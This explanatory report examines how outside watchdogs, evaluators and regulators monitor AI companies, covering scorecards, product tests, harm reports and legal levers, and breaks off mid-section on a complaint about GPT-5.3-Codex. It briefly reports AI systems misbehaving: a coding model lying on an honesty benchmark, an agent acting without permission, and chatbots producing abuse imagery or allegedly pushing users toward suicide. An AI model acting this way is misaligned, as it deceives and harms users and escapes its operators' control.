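# Independent watchdogs and the monitoring of AI companies: what they can see, what they cannot compel, and the case for an oversight body

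## What are AI watchdogs, and how do they differ from regulators?

An AI watchdog is an organisation outside industry and government that monitors AI companies on its own initiative and reports publicly. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, recorded this as a breach, but xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

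Nobody had the power to settle that disagreement. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set or enforce rules, and impose penalties. Given a suitable law, a regulator could have demanded xAI's test records, ruled on what the threshold covered, and fined the company if it was in the wrong. The Midas Project could only publish its finding and hope that someone acted on it. Much of the checking of AI companies is likewise done without legal power, or under agreements that a company is free not to renew.

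### The kinds of outside monitor

Campaign and accountability groups are closest to what people usually mean by "watchdog". The Midas Project keeps a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies, and it takes no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. The Tech Oversight Project works mainly on harm to consumers and competition. It presses Congress and state legislatures for laws on antitrust, online safety, privacy and AI.

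Rating projects use similar evidence to score company commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk.

Academic researchers, such as those at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models or Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, test products that anyone can use and study what companies publish. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares AI developers' published policies on monitoring models after release and finds that about half describe a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Studying documents can't show what the companies do in practice, which may be more or less than they publish.

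Third-party evaluators test a company's models or review its safety practices, usually by agreement with the company. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, test models before release. Developers grant this access voluntarily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that evaluators find the access inconsistent and get days rather than weeks to use it. Transluce, another evaluator, describes its work on standards on its *Governance* page. It also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organisations.

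Most of this testing has gone through external interfaces, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, so evaluators see the model's answers but little of how the developer uses and governs the model internally. Embedded evaluators try to fill that gap by placing staff inside the company with access close to an employee's. A team from METR began embedded work at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

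Government testing institutes are state bodies that study and test AI models but have few or no powers to compel companies to cooperate. The leading example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to an international network of such institutes. AISI (2026) reports that the network has finished its first guidance on good practice, meant partly for third-party evaluators. Even a state body may not get access to models. At the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

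Regulators with legal authority over AI companies include the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and national data protection authorities such as Italy's Garante.

An organisation can have several of these roles at once. METR tests models from outside, works inside Anthropic, and has a contract to help the EU AI Office develop methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

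### Access, authority and independence

Three properties separate these monitors. The first is access, meaning what a monitor can see. Public documents show what a company has chosen to disclose or is legally required to disclose. A monitor needs further access to see unreleased models, test records and internal messages, or to speak to staff. Anthropic says it admits evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, as some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. If that is right, a monitor limited to public evidence will always miss some relevant information, however diligent it is.

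A monitor has authority if it can make a company do something, such as hand over a document, change a practice, delay a release or pay a fine. With influence alone, it may embarrass a company into changing course by publishing a critical report, but the company can also ignore the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if their findings have little effect on the companies' actual decisions.

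Money is the most obvious tie that can compromise a monitor's independence, but not the only one. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes that no frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models) should own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it. It also proposes that the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's member organisations share personnel, ties to the industry and funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator could meet the letter's conditions and still depend on a company's permission to enter the building, or on a small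 group of like-minded donors.

In rough terms, the typical monitor of each kind compares as follows.

| Kind of monitor | Access | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign and accountability groups | Low: public evidence, leaks | Low: publicity, complaints | High where they refuse industry money |
| Rating projects | Low: public evidence, company replies | Low: publicity | High where they refuse industry money |
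| Academic researchers | Low to medium: public products and documents | Low: publication | Medium to high: some rely on company grants or data |
| Third-party evaluators | Medium: models, often briefly | Low: whatever the agreement grants | Medium: the company controls entry |
| Embedded evaluators | High: close to an employee's | Low: whatever the agreement grants | Medium: the company controls entry and some of what they publish |
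| Government testing institutes | Medium: models, by consent | Low: advice to government | Medium: public money, but companies control entry |
| Regulators | Medium: can demand records, but must know what to ask for | High: orders and penalties | Medium: public money, but open to political pressure |

No row is high in all three columns. Embedded evaluators see the most, but in exchange they give up some freedom to publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

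The medium ratings for regulators are the most open to dispute, since in principle a regulator can demand whatever the law allows. But using that right takes expertise, and the EU AI Office has gone to outside organisations, including METR, to buy some of it. Regulators' independence is also in question because they answer to politicians, and AI companies have money to spend on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't show that any official has changed a decision, but it does show why public funding alone isn't enough to justify a high rating for independence.

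### Why outsiders took on the work

Outsiders began checking AI companies' promises because governments had set few rules and the companies had made many voluntary commitments, which are public promises they are not legally required to keep. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a set of these commitments at the White House. One was to let independent experts help test their models before release.

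At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that a larger group of companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the Emirates and Zhipu in China, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

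They also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which risks a company tests for and which safeguards it applies at each level of danger. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. If tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the company must apply a certain safeguard before going further. There was a reasonable case for letting companies write these rules, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. Gallagher grants this even while criticising the results.

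The weakness is that the company also decides whether the condition has been met. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI, which was already selling the model, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity in the wording.

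Companies can also rewrite a framework. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. His role in the policy gives his account more weight than Gallagher's, since she works for a group that campaigns on these issues and chose her examples to make a case.

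Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published less than two weeks after the Seoul summit. The staff wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, "and none with civil society", and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking up.

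Binding rules have since arrived, but companies still write most of their substance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on its signatories. A breach can now have legal consequences. Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a separate, less detailed document, so its fuller policy remained voluntary and the legally binding document left it more discretion. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's light touch, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards into law.

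The gap is wider elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, of the provisions that called for monitoring, over half left it to the regulated party and only 14% named anyone else to do it.

The US government still prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for internal controls, board oversight and outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The public seems closer to Amodei's view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough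 to prevent serious harm.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists studied a version of this problem long before AI. The US Congress delegates work to federal agencies and cannot watch them all. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, officials look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and steps in when they complain. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, such a system gives these outsiders access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in organising.

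McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols are expensive, and much of the effort goes to checking places where nothing is wrong, while alarms shift the cost to outsiders and direct attention to what constituents care about. Congress may therefore be controlling agencies efficiently even when it seems to neglect them. The prospect of an alarm can also deter an agency from straying.

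Later work has qualified this. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews models in which the monitors, called sentinels, have interests of their own. For example, students complain about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high, so a professor who hears only complaints gets a slanted picture of the teaching assistant. A sentinel with extreme views may also raise the alarm so often that the authority ignores it. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that an alarm from a political challenger can be very informative if voters can check the evidence with almost no effort. AI watchdogs' warnings also differ in how easily people can check them. Anyone can compare xAI's 50% rule with a score of 71.9%, but a reader of METR's redacted assessment has to take much more on trust.

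AI companies face few patrols, meaning routine inspections by outsiders. Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent, and Bak-Coleman notes that the idea is borrowed from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down, whereas an embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed to it. California and dozens of countries want to make audits by AI evaluators mandatory, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which would bring the arrangement closer to a patrol. Until then, most outside scrutiny of AI has to work as a fire alarm, responding when someone reports a problem.

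Raising an alarm about an AI company requires someone who can see the problem and someone obliged to respond, and these conditions are seldom met together. Employees have the clearest view, but the signatories of the 2024 letter feared retaliation if they spoke. Campaign groups can speak freely about what becomes public, but that may be limited and come late, and some of the most serious risks arise inside a company before it releases anything.

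A duty to respond is even rarer. Congress could act on a complaint about an agency because it controlled the agency's budget and legal mandate. The Midas Project had no body with similar power to receive its complaint about xAI. SB 53 now lets California's attorney general, but no one else, bring a case over breaches of a published framework. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation goes further by requiring data protection authorities to handle privacy complaints from a person or a nonprofit acting for that person.

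## What can outsiders learn about AI companies from public evidence?

Watchdogs without inside access work from the documents companies publish, the answers companies choose to give, the behaviour of products anyone can use, and accounts of harm in lawsuits and the press. This evidence can show that a company broke a specific promise or that a chatbot has started refusing a topic, but it reveals much less about how a company handles a model before release.

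### Checking promises against documents

The most common method is to break a public promise into yes-or-no questions, look for published evidence on each, and count the results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to assess the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and journalism. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving one point or none. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the others by discussion.

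The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because it lists Palantir once with no points and once with full marks. In either case, most signatories had published no evidence. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. No company earned the point for helping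 citizens understand the technology.

Some high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared any information about risks there.

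The Midas Project (2025) applied a similar test to the Seoul commitments, under which 16 companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Ten did not publicly fulfil every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the companies that had published frameworks had set vague thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed up, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks that month. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had none in June 2026.

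A watchdog can also check a particular release against a company's framework. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on a new model. The timing and the scores make that plausible, but only Google knows which model it used.

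### Catching unannounced changes

A company can drop a commitment from its safety framework without mentioning it in the announcement. To catch this, someone has to keep the old version and compare it with the new one. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Other experts praised the same update for its clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats. Both reactions can be right, and a tracker that recorded only deletions would miss the improvements.

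Gradual change is harder to judge than a single deletion. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that METR's Chris Painter welcomed the new policy's emphasis on public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. He meant that a company could justify one small exception after another. A long-running record of changes, like The Midas Project's, lets readers compare today's policy with the original instead of with last month's. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

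Tracking broken promises can penalize companies that make promises relative to those that make none, because a company with twenty specific commitments will probably break one eventually. Raters can reduce this problem by also marking companies down for making no promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety frameworks because neither had published one.

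### Asking the companies

Some raters also ask companies for information they have not published. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers mostly at Stanford and Princeton invite developers to report on 100 indicators, which cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the project's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

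Part of that fall comes from changes in how transparency was measured. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators for the first time that year and made several of them harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the team had to compile the initial reports on Anthropic and Mistral itself. This matters because Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the leading developers were disclosing less. Companies therefore probably did become less transparent, but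 the 17-point drop is a poor guide to how much.

The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire too. The 2026 version had 35 questions, including new ones about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the index began. In the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that companies had shown little or no interest at first, and that a response from more than half of them "shows that they care". That may be so, although the falling response to the transparency index suggests otherwise. The institute cannot check the answers and has to assume they are true.

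### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index is the broadest of these scorecards. Its staff collect the evidence and seven outside experts grade it:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley
- David Krueger, who works on AI alignment at the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher at HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
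- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- Yi Zeng, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance
- Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth campaign group Encode

For the July 2026 edition, reviewers received evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June and arranged under 37 indicators in six categories. The categories are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers give grades from A to F in the categories that fit their expertise and decide how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each category, then averages the categories to get an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0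 and an F is worth 0.

The table shows the July 2026 scores alongside those from the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The last two columns give category grades for July 2026.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, Dec 2025 | Score, July 2025 | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.64 | B- | B+ |
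| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.10 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | 1.76 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.06 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.62 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | not rated | C- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.23 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.37 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not rated | not rated | F | D- |

Existential safety was the weakest category. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed. Reviewers objected that the leading companies rely on methods that detect dangerous behaviour in a model but do not prevent it.

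In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic led with a C and no other company got more than a D+, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have improved since then, but the top of the table hardly changed between the last two editions. Small changes in these scores mean little. In 2026 the institute added two indicators to the current-harms category, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and Trager joined the panel. The institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's fall of 0.03 reflects the company's conduct or one stricter marker.

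DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all within a year. This probably reflects erratic grading where reviewers have little evidence, rather than equally large changes in the company's safety practices. xAI's decline seems more likely to be real. Its grades dropped in four of the six categories between December and July, and its grade for current harms was already an F.

### Testing public products

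Outsiders can learn some things from a product without its maker's help. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that tracks which subjects chatbots refuse to discuss. They chose 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's polling subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. For each topic they collected passages from Wikipedia, so that refusals would reflect the subject and not offensive wording. The system asks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat the passages at regular intervals and records the refusals. It also runs the passages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

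Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model, but the rates changed. GPT-5 refused less than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, as OpenAI had said it would. Other changes were unannounced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue those who send abortion pills by post. Dai and colleagues present the timing as a lead for journalists and researchers. Their tests show that the product changed, but can't show why or whether anyone at OpenAI intended it.

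Tests of a product have an advantage over documents because they show what the product does. Other researchers can also rerun them, so long as the company leaves their accounts open. Stanford HAI notes that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, which is a good reason to do it. But a test covers only what its designers thought to check. The Future of Life Institute bases part of its current-harms grade on benchmarks from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and others. Some of its reviewers warned that a good result shows little more than "basic functionality", and that companies with good results still had products linked to serious harm.

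### Collecting reports of harm

Reports of harm fill part of that gap, and they are the part of the scorecards closest to the concerns of consumer and child-safety groups. The method is to gather court filings, press investigations and company disclosures, tie each case to a product, and record how the company responded. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers failed xAI on current harms over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and undressed people, including minors, in images. They marked OpenAI down over a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine, a user who died by suicide, alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

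Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. A jury has examined the claims against Meta, while the Raine family's claims are still allegations. Cases become public only when someone notices the harm, connects it to a chatbot, and either has the means to sue or happens to find a reporter. The institute accepts that the public cases probably understate the total, since harms such as psychosis or lost independence of thought are hard to attribute to any one product.

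Comparing companies is harder still. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more lawsuits than an obscure one even if it is safer, so a fair comparison needs a rate of harm per user. Wan and colleagues found that usage is among the things companies disclose least, and without it outsiders can't calculate that rate. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examined how 13 developers report on the effects of their models and found uneven progress. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for it, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They checked, among other things, whether the companies share usage figures and report incidents. Partnership on AI also warns that, under recent laws and voluntary commitments, such information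 is increasingly shared confidentially rather than with the public.

### How a company earns a point

The signatories of the White House text committed to "protecting children", a phrase in a longer list with no further detail. Wang and colleagues turned this phrase into one of the indicators behind their scores: does the company take steps to protect children?

The team went through each company's policies, technical reports and announcements. They also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might count, and checked the sources it returned. Each scorer then had to justify the mark with a quotation. Since the White House had set no standard, the team gave the point for any constructive step that met a defensible minimum.

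Meta got the point for its partnership with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note in the same passage that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could therefore earn this point by signing and announcing a partnership, without changing how its chatbots talk to teenagers. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta a D- for current harms, citing incidents with sexual companion chatbots as well as the jury finding. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues checked whether Meta had taken a step, while the reviewers' grade was based partly on what had happened to users.

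Wang and colleagues gave a company credit even when its other conduct conflicted with the promise, because they wanted a consistent baseline for all 16 companies. They considered this the most defensible standard without clearer guidance from the White House. A stricter test would have meant inventing a standard that the companies had never agreed to. They blame the wording of the commitments, and doubt that commitments this general mean much. This is a fair defence of the scoring, but it also means that a parent can't use the score to judge whether a product is safe for a child.

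### Disclosure is easier to score than conduct

Most of the scorecards have the same problem. Ten of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators fall under information sharing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades in that category. One of the ten concerns system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before a user types anything. Reviewers look for the exact text, a history of changes, and reasons for the main design choices. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but not the descriptions of the tools the model can use. xAI publishes many of Grok's prompts, and the other seven companies publish none.

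xAI began doing so after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025. One caused political censorship and the other led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. Publication has some value here, since outsiders can look for the cause of odd behaviour in the text. But a company could satisfy much of the indicator by posting its existing instructions and leaving the product exactly as it was. Outsiders would also have trouble confirming that the posted text was the one in use. xAI is one of only two companies with anything to show on this indicator, and it failed overall.

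Silence is even harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' study, a zero means that the search found no adequate evidence, but the company may have acted without publishing anything. Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, since a detailed description would help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues grant this, but reply that for each indicator of weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. They also argue that the public can fairly ask for proof when companies have made public promises.

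The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also disagreed about how to judge companies that disclose little. They had almost no information about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there either. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It marks companies down for not disclosing information, which makes sense if the aim is to push them to disclose more. But this makes the grades less convincing as a measure of risk, since a careful but secretive company would get the same grade as a careless one.

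Rankings also depend on what an index counts and how much weight it gives each item. Meta came fourth in the July 2026 index, but a reader who cared only about current harms would rank it below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study, but in the 2025 transparency index it was in the bottom two of the six companies scored in all three editions. One indicator in the safety index records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could decline to sign because it disagrees with the policy, and its refusal would be little evidence of how well it tests its models.

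Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, even though their customers can build in the safety controls they need and outsiders can inspect the models. This is a reasonable point about where some safeguards belong, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework after promising one in Seoul. Axios also observed that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. A panel of sceptics might well have given existential safety less weight. The institute responds that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gave them fixed descriptions of each grade, and left the weighting to their judgement. It also publishes the evidence they saw, which is more useful than the grades to a reader who distrusts the panel,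 because that reader can grade the companies again with different weights.

Different weights can't help outsiders assess models that the public never sees. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and tests such as AI Watchman work only on products that outsiders can reach. A company may use a more capable model internally for months, to write code or do research, and leave almost no public trace. The Future of Life Institute asks about this in its questionnaire and has an indicator for how companies monitor the models they use internally. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its external testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders had finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute's reviewers could not see from this what the model had done during that period.

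## What can a watchdog do with its findings, and has it worked?

A watchdog can't order an AI company to do anything, so it has to persuade someone else to act on its findings. It can embarrass the company in public, complain to an authority with legal powers, help injured people sue, or press the legislators, customers and investors the company depends on. AI companies have backed down in several cases since 2024, mostly when an official had the power to stop them or the people complaining could sue on their own behalf.

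### How each lever works

Publicity is the easiest tool for a watchdog to use. A company needs users, recruits and officials to trust it, so a damaging report gives it a reason to change course. Publicity works best when the finding is easy to understand and the company loses little by giving way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. About a year later, after an intense backlash, the New York Times reported that Brockman would not fulfil the pledge, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. This was a setback for the fund, but it still had other backers, and the decision did not change how OpenAI builds or tests its models.

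A watchdog can report its findings in a complaint to an authority that can demand records and impose penalties. The watchdog usually has no say in what happens next and may never learn whether the authority opened an investigation.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, pay damages or stop doing something. But American federal courts generally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, so a nonprofit that merely objects to a company's conduct can rarely sue in its own name. Advocacy groups can instead represent people who say a product harmed them. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, and that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings,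 as Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) report in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*.

Freedom-of-information requests apply to governments, not companies. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The agency then has to justify to a judge whatever it withholds. These requests become more useful as governments test more models, because governments then hold more of the evidence about companies.

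Pressure on legislators is slow, but it can create the authority that watchdogs lack. Encode and the Secure AI Project were among the nonprofits that sponsored California's SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They did not get everything they wanted, because before the bill passed legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Companies now send confidential summaries of those assessments to a state office, so the public cannot read assessments of the models that watchdogs already find hardest to study.

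Customers and investors can influence a company by taking their money elsewhere. A business customer can ask for evidence of safety before it signs a contract, although an ordinary user has little ability to judge such evidence. Investors care about fines and lawsuits. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell buyers about serious legal risks, so a complaint that leads to an investigation can also affect the value of a company's shares. Investors therefore have much more reason to care about safety failures that become public than about those that don't.

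### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53, a law that only one official can enforce. It said OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk without applying the safeguards against misalignment that its own Preparedness Framework required. SB 53 had taken effect the month before, so a company could now be breaking the law by failing to follow its own framework.

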